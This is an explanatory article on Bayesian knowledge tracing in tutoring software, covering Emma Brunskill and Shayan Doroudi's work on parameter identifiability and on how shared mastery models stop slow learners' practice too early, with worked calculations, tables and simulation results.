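# Emma Brunskill on the equity and identifiability of knowledge tracing models

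## How knowledge tracing decides that a student has learned a skill, and the early warnings

Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows and updates the estimate after each answer. Tutoring software uses the estimate mainly to decide whether to set another question on a skill or move the student on. If the estimate is too high, the student moves on to harder material without the skill it builds on, and if it is too low, the student spends time on questions that teach nothing new.

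Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote two papers with Shayan Doroudi on how such estimates go wrong. Their 2017 paper concerns whether data can determine the parameters of the most common model. Their 2019 paper, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, used simulated students to find out which students the software stops too early. By then the model was about 25 years old, and people had been worried about it for about as long.

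### Practice until mastery

In an ordinary course, every student gets roughly the same amount of practice, and the results differ. In mastery learning, each student practices a skill until he or she has learned it, so the amount of practice varies. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) explain in *Modeling Student Knowledge* that students in older mastery courses studied, took a separate test, and went back to study if they failed. Knowledge tracing does away with the separate test because every answer to a practice question is also evidence of what the student knows.

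The method was developed in the ACT Programming Tutor, a Carnegie Mellon program that taught students to write short pieces of code, at first mostly in Lisp. Its designers broke programming down into several hundred small rules, and each section of the course introduced a few of them. Every student did a fixed set of exercises, and then the tutor set remedial exercises until it estimated at least a 0.95 probability that the student knew each rule in the section. This probability is called the mastery threshold, and 0.95 is still the usual choice.

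When the same group put its algebra and geometry tutors into high schools, students had about two class periods a week at the computer, which was not always enough time to reach mastery. The group therefore capped the number of problems in each section, and students who reached the cap moved on whether or not they had mastered the section's skills. Corbett and colleagues report that at the group's research school in Pittsburgh, only 18% of students on average mastered every skill in a section.

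### The four parameters

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is the model behind that estimate. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, still count it among the most widely used models of student learning. In BKT a student either knows a skill or does not, and four probabilities describe everything else:

- P(L0), initial knowledge: the probability that the student knows the skill before the first question.
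- P(T), the learning rate: the probability of moving from not knowing to knowing at one practice opportunity, meaning one question on the skill.
- P(G), guess: the probability of a correct answer without the skill.
- P(S), slip: the probability of a wrong answer with it.

The standard model has no forgetting, so a student who has learned a skill keeps it. Write P(L) for the current estimate that the student knows the skill. Each answer changes it in two steps, which van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, sets out compactly. The first step is Bayes' rule. After a correct answer,

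P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − P(S)) / [P(L)(1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L))P(G)]

and after an incorrect one,

P(L | incorrect) = P(L)P(S) / [P(L)P(S) + (1 − P(L))(1 − P(G))].

The top line in each case is the probability that the student knows the skill and gives this answer. The bottom line adds the probability that the student gives the same answer without knowing it. Then comes the learning step, which allows for the chance that the student picked up the skill from the question itself:

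new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))P(T).

A student might have a current estimate of 0.4, with a learning rate of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step then raises it to 0.775. An incorrect answer lowers the estimate to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.077, and the learning step then raises it to 0.169. The model applies the same learning rate after right and wrong answers, so it counts even a mistake as practice. Two more correct answers after the first would raise the estimate from 0.775 to 0.945 and then to 0.989, past the threshold.

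For each skill, developers choose the four numbers that best fit earlier students' answers, and the software then applies them to every later student. In 2017, Doroudi and Brunskill entered the dispute over identifiability, which is about whether those answers can determine all four values.

### Sudden and gradual learning

For any one student, BKT allows only two levels of performance. With the numbers above, the chance of a correct answer is 0.2 until the moment of learning and 0.9 ever after. The additive factor model (AFM) has no such moment. For a single skill its formula is

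P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β + γi))),

where θ is the student's ability, β the difficulty of the skill, i the number of the practice opportunity, and γ the learning rate, here meaning the gain from each opportunity. If θ − β is −1 and γ is 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.50 at the fifth question, 0.73 at the tenth and 0.95 at the twentieth. Nothing in the formula corresponds to "knowing" the skill. Anyone who wants to use AFM to stop practice has to pick a level of accuracy and call that mastery, and Doroudi and Brunskill note that researchers have mostly used it for something else, namely to study learning curves after the fact.

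It is hard to tell from a class's results whether students learn a skill gradually or suddenly. Van de Sande showed that averaging BKT over many students produces a smooth exponential curve, because their jumps from not knowing the skill to knowing it come at different times. A class average can therefore climb steadily even if every student learns suddenly.

Standard BKT's parameters do not vary between students, so two students with the same answers get the same estimate. AFM gives each student a separate ability parameter but, as Liu and Koedinger point out in *Variations in learning rate*, not a separate learning rate.

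### The warning from the Lisp tutor

The tutor's own designers found a problem with using a single set of parameters. In *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, Corbett and Anderson (1992) tested whether mastery learning with the tutor brought all students to the same level. If it did, the number of exercises a student had needed should not predict their score on a later quiz. The study followed 25 students in an introductory programming class through 40 required exercises and an average of 23 remedial ones. Students who needed more exercises to reach mastery tended to do worse on the quiz, with a correlation of −0.44. An earlier assessment of the tutor had found a correlation of −0.52.

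Corbett and Anderson suspected that averaging across students skewed the model's estimates. The parameters varied by rule but not by student, so the estimates would be too low for students who were doing well and too high for those making many errors. Strong students would be "overlearning" even though they did few remedial exercises, and weak students would be "underlearning" even though they did many.

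A small calculation makes the mechanism visible. Suppose three students start at 0.4, with guess and slip as before, and each gives one wrong answer followed by three right ones. Their true learning rates differ: 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3. The correct estimate after each answer would be:

| Answer | Learning rate 0.02 | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.095 | 0.169 | 0.354 |
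| Right | 0.335 | 0.530 | 0.798 |
| Right | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.963 |
| Right | 0.915 | 0.967 | 0.994 |

Software that uses the middle rate for everybody stops all three students after the fourth answer. The fast learner had passed 0.95 one question earlier. The slow learner is at 0.915 and should have had another question. A slow learner will usually make more mistakes than in this example and so get more practice than the others, but still not enough.

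To see whether students differed in this way, Corbett and Anderson split the class by quiz score and fitted the parameters again for each half. Average initial knowledge was 0.63 for the better half and 0.49 for the other, and the average learning rate was 0.53 against 0.48. These differences fit the explanation but do not prove it. The quiz took place in a different coding environment from the tutor, and it counted towards a course, so the better students may have prepared more. Corbett and Anderson also suggested that some students might be learning rules that worked only in the tutor's exercises.

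### What individual weights repaired

The obvious remedy was to let the parameters vary by student. Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling*, thought that one student's answers were too few to estimate four parameters for every rule. They gave each student four weights instead, one for each type of parameter, which applied across all the rules. The adjusted value of a parameter p with weight w is

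pw / (pw + 1 − p),

which amounts to multiplying the odds by w. A learning rate of 0.1 with a weight of 2, for instance, becomes 0.18.

When they calculated the weights afterwards from each student's complete record, the correlation between predicted and actual test scores rose to 0.51, in a setting where the standard model had failed to pick up individual differences. But a working tutor has to decide while the student is still practising, before the record is complete. So they estimated the weights from each student's errors in the required exercises, and tested this on 20 college students.

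The second of the three tests was the most informative, because the students had by then worked to mastery on everything it covered. The model predicted that they would get 87% of the exercises right, and they got 76%. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.31, which is not statistically significant with 20 students. The number of errors students made while using the tutor was a much better predictor of their test scores, with a correlation of −0.63, almost exactly the same as before the repair. Students who had struggled in practice still tended to do worse on the test, even though all of them had met the tutor's criterion for mastery.

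Later results were more favorable to knowledge tracing as a way of teaching. In a study that Corbett and colleagues described in 2000, 25 students worked to mastery with individual weights, while 21 others did only the required problems. In the mastery group, 56% reached 90% correct, compared with 24% in the other group. Any criticism of knowledge tracing should be weighed against this large gain from adaptive practice. But the model still overestimated scores on all three tests, predicting 94%, 89% and 86% when students actually scored 88%, 81% and 81%.

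The overestimate seems to have persisted because students with weak factual knowledge of the material had learned rules specific to the tutor, such as choosing whichever operator the on-screen display of skills had not yet ticked off. Follow-up work pointed to this possibility, which had been raised in 1992. The weaker a student's factual knowledge, the more the model overestimated the test score, with a correlation of −0.63. Low motivation seemed unlikely, since the students who fell short spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting did not fit either, because how long ago students had met the material made no difference.

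Individual weights can correct a learning rate that is wrong for a particular student, but they don't prevent the model from counting a rule as learned when it works only inside the tutor. Doroudi and Brunskill later interpreted the poor scores that remained as a sign that the model's form might be wrong as well as its parameter values.

### Individual models in 2012

Brunskill had studied the problem before working on it with Doroudi. In *The Impact on Individualizing Student Models on Necessary Practice Opportunities*, Lee and Brunskill (2012) looked beyond the accuracy of a model's predictions to their effect on how much practice a student would get. They compared a population model, with one set of BKT parameters for everybody, with models fitted to each student separately. In the separate models, all four parameters could vary between students, and no values were shared and then adjusted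 by student weights. For each kind of model, they calculated how many questions a student would get before being counted as having mastered the skill.

The population model often disagreed with the individual models. Judged by the individual models, it would have given a considerable fraction of students too much or too little practice, and some would have moved on without having learned the skill.

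That standard is also the weak point of the result. Yudelson, Koedinger and Gordon (2013), in *Individualized Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Models*, objected that Lee and Brunskill gave no confidence intervals and did not test whether the individual models predicted students' answers better than the population model. Without that test, part of the disagreement between the models could be noise. Four parameters are a lot to estimate from one student's answers on one skill, which is why the designers of the Lisp tutor had settled for weights.

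Yudelson and colleagues then tested separate parameters for each student, using records of 3,310 students in an algebra course and 6,043 in a preparatory one, with millions of answers in each. Giving each student a separate level of initial knowledge made almost no difference. A separate learning rate gave a small but consistent improvement. In the preparatory course, the share of answers that the model predicted correctly rose from 82.3% to 83.0%. They scored the models on students left out of the fitting, whose own learning rates were unknown, so the gain came from better estimates for the skills. The result supports Lee and Brunskill's premise that students differ in how fast they learn, but it is slightly at odds with the Lisp class of 1992, where the two halves had differed more in what they knew at the start.

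The three students in the table show that a small gain in predicting answers can accompany a real difference in when practice stops. Yudelson and colleagues saw this as the practical value of Lee and Brunskill's finding, because individual parameters could save time for stronger students and give more time to struggling ones. Lee and Brunskill had not framed the result as a question of equity, and neither had Corbett and Anderson. Doroudi and Brunskill observed in 2019 that nobody had yet measured how unequal the outcomes might be.

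## 2017: whether the parameters of Bayesian knowledge tracing can be recovered from data

Individual weights and individual models both assume that students' answers can determine the parameter values. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that the answers cannot do so, even with large amounts of data. Gweon, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning*, still listed identifiability among BKT's well-recognized problems, and added that it was poorly understood and that it was unclear how to deal with it.

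### Three models with the same performance curve

Beck and Chang based their argument on three sets of parameters, all with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip probability of 0.05. In the first, students never guess correctly, and 56% know the skill at the start. In the second, a student without the skill has a 0.30 chance of guessing correctly, the highest value that the fitting program for Carnegie Mellon's Cognitive Tutors allowed, and 36% start out knowing the skill. In the third, the guess probability is 0.53, and only 1% start out knowing the skill. That guess probability would look absurd in algebra, but it is similar to the values for Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, which uses speech recognition to score children reading aloud and tends to accept words they have misread.

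All three models predict the same average performance, with about 53% of answers correct on the first question, 61% on the third and 79% on the tenth. But their estimates of the share of students who know the skill by the tenth question are 83%, 75% and 62%. Beck and Chang concluded that an infinite family of models fits any such data equally well, and that asking which one is correct makes no sense. The parameter values a researcher got would depend on how the optimization software searched for them.

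A tutor would act differently depending on the model. Beck and Chang calculated that a typical student would need 24 practice opportunities to reach mastery under the no-guess model and 32 under the one with the highest guess probability. (The parameters as printed give 21 and 29, the same gap.) The Reading Tutor also gave instruction on a word whenever its estimate of the child's knowledge fell below a threshold, so whether a child got help could depend on which parameters the software had returned.

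### Prior beliefs about learning

Beck and Chang used Dirichlet priors to choose between models that the data could not distinguish. These priors express a belief about a parameter as a number of imaginary observations. For initial knowledge, they entered 9 cases of a student knowing the word and 6 of not knowing it, which gives an average of 0.6. They entered 2 and 9 for the learning rate, 19 and 9 for guess, and 1 and 15 for slip. Fitting then adds the real observations to the imaginary ones, so the estimates for a word with little data stay close to the prior, while those for a word with a lot of data can move well away from it.

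They tested this on 360 children, mostly between six and eight years old, who read about 1.95 million words with the Reading Tutor in the 2002–2003 school year. They treated each of 3,532 distinct words as a separate skill, fitted the models on half the children, and tested them on the other half. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On the test half, the model with priors scored 0.620 and the model without them 0.614 (each ± 0.002). Both scored 0.653 on the half used for fitting.

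The priors barely changed the predictions but greatly changed the parameters. Beck and Chang picked three words at random, "twist", "Rome" and "bought", from those with little, moderate and plentiful data. Without priors, the model implied that children needed 22,313, 5,306 and 302 exposures to master them. With priors, the numbers were 15, 16 and 24. About a quarter of all the words had a learning rate of 0.002 or less without priors, and none did with them. The estimates of initial knowledge also became more believable. A word's frequency in English explained 16% of the variation in these estimates with priors and 1% without, although Beck and Chang had not used word frequency to set the priors.

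### What an average curve leaves out

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, accepted that fitted parameters are often strange but rejected the explanation that the model is not identifiable. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different probability distributions over the data. The data here are each student's sequence of answers, which an average curve only summarizes. Two models can predict the same number of correct answers to each question but make different predictions about whether the same students keep answering correctly.

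Beck and Chang's own three models disagree after just two questions:

| | Guess 0 | Guess 0.30 | Guess 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| First answer correct | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.534 |
| First two answers both correct | 0.505 | 0.395 | 0.309 |
| First answer correct, second wrong | 0.027 | 0.139 | 0.225 |
| Estimated knowledge after one correct answer | 1.000 | 0.676 | 0.116 |

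If nobody can guess, a correct answer proves that the student knows the skill, and only a slip can make the next answer wrong, so a right answer is rarely followed by a wrong one. In the model with the highest guess probability, almost every correct first answer is a guess, and the second answer is nearly as uncertain as the first. In a class of 100, about 50, 40 or 31 students would get both questions right, depending on the model, so data from even one large class could be enough to distinguish the first model from the last.

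The average curve comes from running the model forward without using students' answers. Van de Sande had already pointed out that researchers used BKT in two ways, as a full hidden Markov model and as the simpler associated Markov chain. A hidden Markov model describes something that moves between unobservable states, each of which produces visible results with its own probabilities. In BKT, the states are knowing and not knowing the skill, and the results are right and wrong answers. Fitting the full model, as Pradhan and colleagues explain, means evaluating how well it accounts for a student's entire sequence of responses. This uses the information that the average curve leaves out.

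### A proof from three answers

Doroudi and Brunskill used an existing result about hidden Markov models to show that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. Their paper appeared at the 2017 International Conference on Educational Data Mining, whose program also includes Junchen Feng's *Identifiability of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*. The proof below is more elementary than theirs and covers the standard model, in which students do not forget.

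Let d = 1 − P(S) − P(G). This is the difference between a student's accuracy with the skill and without it. The probability that a student still does not know the skill at question t is (1 − P(L0))(1 − P(T))^(t−1), so the average curve is

P(correct at question t) = A − B·r^(t−1),

where A = 1 − P(S), B = d(1 − P(L0)) and r = 1 − P(T). The curve has three constants and the model has four parameters, which is why Beck and Chang could find so many models with the same curve. Initial knowledge and guess affect it only through B, which is 0.42 in all three of their sets, apart from rounding.

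The share of correct answers on the first three questions, p1, p2 and p3, fixes the three constants:

r = (p3 − p2) / (p2 − p1), B = (p2 − p1) / (1 − r), A = p1 + B.

The fourth piece of information is the covariance of the first two answers, meaning the probability that both are correct minus p1·p2. These answers are related only through what the student knows. A student who knows the skill at the first question certainly knows it at the second, while one who does not has a probability P(T) of knowing it by then, and the difference between these is r. The covariance is therefore d²·r·P(L0)(1 − P(L0)), which simplifies to

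covariance = r·B·(d − B).

Since r and B are already known, this gives d = B + covariance / (r·B). The four parameters are then slip = 1 − A, learning rate = 1 − r, guess = A − d, and initial knowledge = 1 − B/d.

In the middle set, for example, the first three questions have averages of 0.534, 0.576 and 0.613. The unrounded averages give r = 0.9, B = 0.416 and A = 0.95. The covariance is 0.395 − 0.307 = 0.088, so d is 0.65. Guess is then 0.30 and initial knowledge is 0.36, which are the correct values.

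The proof fails in three cases:

- B = 0. Either every student knows the skill from the start, so the answers contain no evidence about guessing or learning, or knowing the skill makes no difference to accuracy.
- r = 0. Everyone knows the skill by the second question. Only the first answer depends on guess and initial knowledge, and one number cannot fix both.
- r = 1. Nobody learns, so the average curve is flat. Here only the method breaks down. If some students know the skill, others do not, and those who know it are more accurate, three answers from each student are enough to recover the guess and slip probabilities and the size of each group.

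### Too few answers in practice

A proof of this kind assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, but a school has only a limited number of students. In *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), an email exchange among statisticians about when data "identify" a parameter, Liza Semenova thought the most important distinction was probably between structural and practical identifiability. Parameters are structurally identifiable if unlimited data would determine them, and practically identifiable if the available data are enough to do so. Doroudi and Brunskill's theorem is about structural identifiability.

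In the middle set, average performance rises by only 0.042 between the first question and the second. With 100 students, the standard error of that rise is about 0.056, larger than the rise itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rise would take about 18,000 students. Real fitting programs do better because they use all of a student's answers, not just the first three, but small classes and short exercises can still produce large errors.

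Fitting a separate model to each student is even harder. In standard BKT a student learns a given skill only once, so the record contains at most one instance of learning from which to estimate that student's learning rate. Asking more questions after the student has learned the skill improves the estimate of the slip probability but adds almost no information about the learning rate.

A shortage of data may also explain some of Beck and Chang's results better than their own theory does. Of their three words, those with more data had less absurd estimates. Three words are little evidence, but more data would reduce sampling error without removing formal non-identifiability. The priors were a sensible remedy in either case, because they matter most where there is least evidence. But Beck and Chang's main conclusion, that even large quantities of answers are insufficient without prior beliefs,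 no longer holds.

Poor optimization can produce strange parameter values too. Beck and Chang had ruled this out, attributing the problem to several equally good best fits rather than a search stuck at an inferior one. But in *Optimizing Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with Neural Network Parameter Generation*, Badrinath and Pardos describe how the usual methods can settle on poor solutions, which make the predictions worse and the parameters less meaningful. A researcher can check for this fairly easily by starting the search from many different points and comparing how well the results fit the answer sequences.

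The 2017 paper did not end the confusion. Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning meets Assessment*, cited it along with Beck and Chang and still wrote that without constraints BKT's parameters are not identifiable, "especially if the forgetting parameter is included." Their example comes from a version of BKT in which students can forget. In the long run, the share of students who know a skill settles at

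learning rate / (learning rate + forgetting rate),

so a learning rate of 0.1 with a forgetting rate of 0.02 gives the same share, 83%, as rates of 0.3 and 0.06. Deonovic and colleagues are right that this share cannot determine both rates. But it is another average. Students with the higher rates switch between knowing and not knowing three times as often, and that shows in the order of their answers.

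Forgetting does create one real ambiguity. Suppose students can both learn and forget a skill. Every sequence of answers then keeps the same probability if we swap the labels "knows" and "does not know", exchange the learning and forgetting rates, and adjust the other parameters to match. Requiring that students be more accurate with the skill than without it removes this ambiguity. Standard BKT does not need this rule as long as some students learn during practice, because only its "knows" state is permanent.

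*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (October 2026) notes that researchers usually add forgetting to a model because it improves the fit, then examine the resulting rates without testing whether they can be recovered from the data. In the model it studies, the forgetting parameter can be recovered exactly from inputs designed for that purpose, but the estimate degenerates on observational data. Records from ordinary tutoring are observational, so a parameter that is identifiable in principle may not be recoverable from them in practice.

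### When the best fit makes no sense

More students and better optimization bring the estimates closer to the best fit, but they do not help if the best-fitting parameters contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. Doroudi and Brunskill call this problem semantic model degeneracy. They argued that researchers had confused it with non-identifiability, although it can occur even when there is only one best fit. What counts as degenerate depends on the setting. A guess probability of 0.53 is reasonable for a speech recognizer that accepts misread words, but would be suspicious for students typing answers to algebra problems.

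To see where such values might come from, Doroudi and Brunskill generated data from other models of learning and fitted BKT to that data. The fitted parameters could be degenerate even though nothing was wrong with the data. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that BKT describes how students really learn.

The covariance shows how this can happen. In a large class of identical students who learn gradually, accuracy might rise steadily from 0.3 on the first question to 0.6 on the tenth. Because the students are all at the same stage, whether one of them got the ninth question right doesn't help predict whether that student will get the tenth right, so the covariance between the two answers is zero. Under BKT, however, accuracy can rise this way only if students jump from a low level to a high one at different times. Those who have jumped should then get more questions right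 than those who have not, so the covariance should be positive.

If the high level is 0.95, as one would expect of students who know a skill, then 46% of the class must have learned it by the tenth question for the average to reach 0.6. The covariance of the last two answers would then be about 0.10. If the high level is only 0.65, 86% must have learned the skill, and the covariance is about 0.014, which is much closer to the truth. The second version follows the average curve less closely but fits the sequences of answers much better. A fitting program would therefore select it, even though it implies that students who know the skill get 35% of questions wrong.

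The students in this class are still learning the skill, not slipping, but the model can represent a half-learned skill only as one already learned with a high slip probability. Forbidding high slip values would make the parameters look plausible, but it would push the fit back towards the first version, in which nearly half the class has fully learned a skill that nobody has. Beck and Chang's priors would have the same effect, but more weakly, at least until the data outweighed them.

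The mistake matters most when the software uses the model to determine whether a student can stop practicing. With the second version, a 0.95 mastery threshold means being 95% sure that the student has reached a level of 65% correct answers. In 2019, Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to simulated students who learned gradually and obtained slip probabilities of 0.41 to 0.45, which means that a student who had supposedly mastered the skill would answer fewer than 60% of questions correctly.

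## 2019: simulations of who is stopped too early

A tutor that accepts 60% accuracy as mastery stops nearly all students before they have learned the skill. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (2019), Doroudi and Brunskill examined whether such mistakes affect some students more than others. They simulated slow and fast learners and applied the same stopping rules to both. In a simulation, the researcher knows exactly when each student learns a skill, which nobody can observe in real students.

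### Equal knowledge, unequal time

Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable if students from different groups reach the same level of knowledge, even if one group takes longer. They describe this as a value judgment and do not claim it is the only reasonable definition. Slow learners represent less advantaged students, such as those from poorer families who have had little good teaching, or those with gaps from earlier courses.

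The simulated students are a loose stand-in for real ones. In the first experiment, slow and fast learners differ only in their learning rate, and both start out knowing nothing, so the experiment doesn't include a student who learns quickly but has missed a year of school.

Giving everybody an enormous amount of practice would easily satisfy the definition, but it would be useless. Doroudi and Brunskill therefore also counted extra practice, meaning the questions students answered after they had already learned the skill. They preferred rules that wasted little time, and as a secondary matter of equity they wanted the waste to be similar for both groups.

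### One model for two kinds of learner

The simulated students in the first experiment learned exactly as BKT assumes. Slow learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and fast learners 0.3, with guess and slip both at 0.2. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated 200 students, each equally likely to be slow or fast, gave each student 20 questions, and fitted one BKT model to all the answers. Using one model for everybody is realistic. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025), a simulation study of equation solving, also did not fit parameters to individual students, in line with the actual settings of the tutor Lynnette.

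The mixed model had a learning rate of 0.096, a guess probability of 0.209, a slip probability of 0.203 and an initial knowledge probability of 0.071, although no student knew the skill at the start. The initial knowledge estimate is probably above zero because the class's average learning rate falls over time, while BKT allows only one constant rate. The average is 0.175 at the first question, halfway between the two groups' rates. After ten questions, 97% of the fast learners have learned the skill but only 40% of the slow ones, so the average rate among students who have yet to learn it is close to 0.05. A positive initial knowledge estimate makes up for the faster learning at the start by treating a few students as if they already knew the skill.

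Doroudi and Brunskill then ran 5,000 new learners of each kind through each stopping rule. The "true models" are the ones that generated the data, one for each group. The averages for extra questions cover only students who learned the skill.

| Stopping rule | Slow, not learned | Fast, not learned | Slow, extra questions | Fast, extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed BKT | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
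| True models | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| AFM | 0.2% | 0.02% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

With the mixed model, the equity gap is 5.2 percentage points. Corbett and Anderson had suspected the same pattern in the Lisp tutor.

Even so, the mixed model did far better than giving every student the same number of questions. To narrow the gap as much with a fixed number, Doroudi and Brunskill would have had to give students about 46 more questions on average. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) repeated the simulation in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* with 200 learners of each kind. The slow learners answered 23.5 questions on average and 95% of them learned the skill, while the fast learners answered 8.3 and all of them learned it. If everyone had answered 16 questions,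 which is about the same total, 44% of the slow learners and 0.3% of the fast ones would have finished without learning the skill.

The true models narrow the gap by 4.2 points, to 1.0 point. Of those 4.2 points, 2.5 come from slow learners doing better and 1.7 from fast learners doing worse, because the fast learners lose some of their extra practice. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, later discussed the objection that it may be wrong to hold advanced students back just to narrow a gap. The objection is simple to answer here, because a threshold of 0.95 allows up to 5% of students to stop without the skill, and anyone who finds that too many can raise the threshold for both groups, though students would then need more practice. Doroudi and Brunskill found that the remaining 1.0-point gap was not systematic, since at some other learning rates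 the slow learners did slightly better than the fast learners.

### Four correct answers

The effect of the mixed model is easiest to see in a student who gets the first four questions right. These are the estimates after each answer, including the learning step:

| Correct answers | Mixed model | Slow learner's true model | Fast learner's true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
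| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The mixed model stops practice after the fourth answer, which is correct for a fast learner. But about one in six slow learners with the same four answers does not yet know the skill. A fifth correct answer would have brought the slow learner's true estimate to 0.96.

Both of the mixed model's errors contribute to stopping the student too early. If its initial knowledge had been zero instead of 0.071, its estimate after four answers would have been 0.91, and the student would have had another question.

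Only about 8 in 1,000 slow learners would begin with four correct answers, so this case accounts for little of the 5.5%. After a long run of mistakes, the mixed model and the slow learner's model make the same decision, because both require four correct answers in a row. The rest of the 5.5% comes from the sequences in between, where the mixed model passes the threshold a question or so too early. This fits the averages in the first table, where the true model gives slow learners only 0.6 more extra questions than the mixed one.

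### Correct answers in a row

Many teaching platforms use no statistical model and stop practice after a set number of consecutive correct answers. ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, has used three in a row. The rule has no learning rate, but it produced a gap of 9.4 points, larger than the mixed model's.

A student who does not know the skill has a 0.8% chance of guessing three particular questions correctly. But a slow learner takes 20 questions on average to learn the skill, and a fast learner takes 3.3, so the slow learner has many more opportunities for a lucky run. Requiring five correct answers in a row makes such runs much rarer and nearly removes the gap between the two groups, though both then get about ten extra questions.

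A small experiment with real students also favored the stricter rule. In *Defining Mastery* (2015), Kelly, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned ASSISTments users to different thresholds, then tested whether they could transfer the skill to a new problem. Of the 33 students who reached three correct answers in a row, 17 solved it, compared with 16 of the 23 who reached five. Knowledge tracing with a 0.95 threshold did no better than three in a row, with 31 of 60 students solving the problem. The groups were too small to be sure of the size of the difference, and Kelly and colleagues did not compare slow and fast learners.

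Doroudi and Brunskill warn that it may be hard to know in advance how many correct answers in a row to require. They cite a finding from Khan Academy, a website of free lessons and exercises, which at one time required ten. Students who took longer to reach ten in a row were more likely to get the next question wrong than those who answered their first ten correctly.

### Students who learn gradually

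In the second experiment, the students learned gradually, as AFM assumes. Their abilities had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and their learning rates were 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. Doroudi and Brunskill again fitted a BKT model to a mixed group of 200, and this time also fitted separate models to 200 slow learners and 200 fast learners.

AFM has no specific moment when a learner acquires a skill, so the measure here is the learner's probability of answering the next question correctly at the point when the software declares mastery, averaged over 500 learners of each kind.

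| Stopping rule | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed BKT | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate BKT models | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Three correct in a row | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| AFM | 0.955 | 0.962 |

Separate BKT models left the gap at 0.11 and made both groups worse off. The low accuracy reflects the degenerate slip probabilities that BKT produces when it has to describe gradual learning as a single jump. Here they were 0.448 for slow learners and 0.435 for fast ones. Doroudi and Brunskill searched the entire range of parameter values, so these estimates are unlikely to have come from a search that got stuck at a local optimum.

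The gap between the groups arises in much the same way as it does under the three-in-a-row rule. A slow learner's accuracy rises half as fast, so the student answers twice as many questions at each level and has more chances to produce a run of correct answers long enough to end practice while still weak. Fitting a model only to slow learners does not prevent this, because the model still assumes that learning happens in one jump. It also makes the test easier to pass, because this model starts from a higher estimate than the mixed model and gives more weight to a correct answer and less to a wrong one. After four correct answers at the start, the slow learners' model reaches an estimate of 0.98 and stops, while the fast learners' model reaches 0.945 and requires a fifth.

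Pelánek's *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* found the same kind of premature stopping in a different simulation. The simulated students progressed through many small degrees of knowledge, and BKT with a 0.95 threshold nearly always declared mastery too soon. Pelánek also showed that the fitted slip depends on how long the records are, falling from 0.31 with 15 answers per student to 0.07 with 50.

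That matters for the 2019 result, because the fits used only 20 answers per student. By the twentieth question, a slow learner of average ability gets 27% right and a fast one 50%, and almost nobody in either group has reached 95%. BKT was therefore fitted to data with hardly any examples of mastery. Longer records would probably have given lower slip estimates and later stopping, but might not have closed the gap.

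Real systems may also limit the slip probability. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues capped the guess and slip probabilities at 0.3 when they fitted BKT for Rori, an online math tutor (*How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, 2025). Such a cap would have ruled out all three 2019 models. It makes the model react more strongly to both mistakes and correct answers, so its effect on slow learners is hard to predict without rerunning the simulation.

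Another reason not to blame the gap on gradual learning alone is that students within each group also differed in ability, and standard BKT has no parameter for that. For a slow learner, one standard deviation of ability has the same effect as 20 practice questions. The separate models for each group still averaged over these large differences. A simulation with no ability differences within each group would show how much of the problem comes from BKT's assumption that students learn in a sudden jump.

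### Whether the additive factor model is fairer

AFM came closest to equal outcomes in both experiments, and Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that it may be a more equitable choice even when it is the wrong model. Their AFM rule refits the formula after every answer, using only that student's record, to estimate both ability and learning rate. It stops practice when the lowest of the last three accuracy estimates reaches the threshold, which guards against a single estimate that is too high by chance.

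AFM generated the simulated students in the second experiment, so its success there shows that a correct model can produce nearly equal outcomes, as the true BKT models did in the first experiment. It doesn't show that AFM works well when its assumptions are wrong. The first experiment tested that by applying AFM to students who learned suddenly. Almost all of them learned the skill, but slow learners got 19.4 extra questions and fast learners 9.7. By the secondary standard of equal waste, AFM was the least equitable rule in the table. The five-in-a-row rule did almost as well for slow learners with half the extra practice.

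Doroudi and Brunskill lowered AFM's threshold to 0.8 for the first experiment, because students with a slip probability of 0.2 can never have a higher probability of answering correctly. This also favored AFM, since a real tutor would not know that ceiling in advance.

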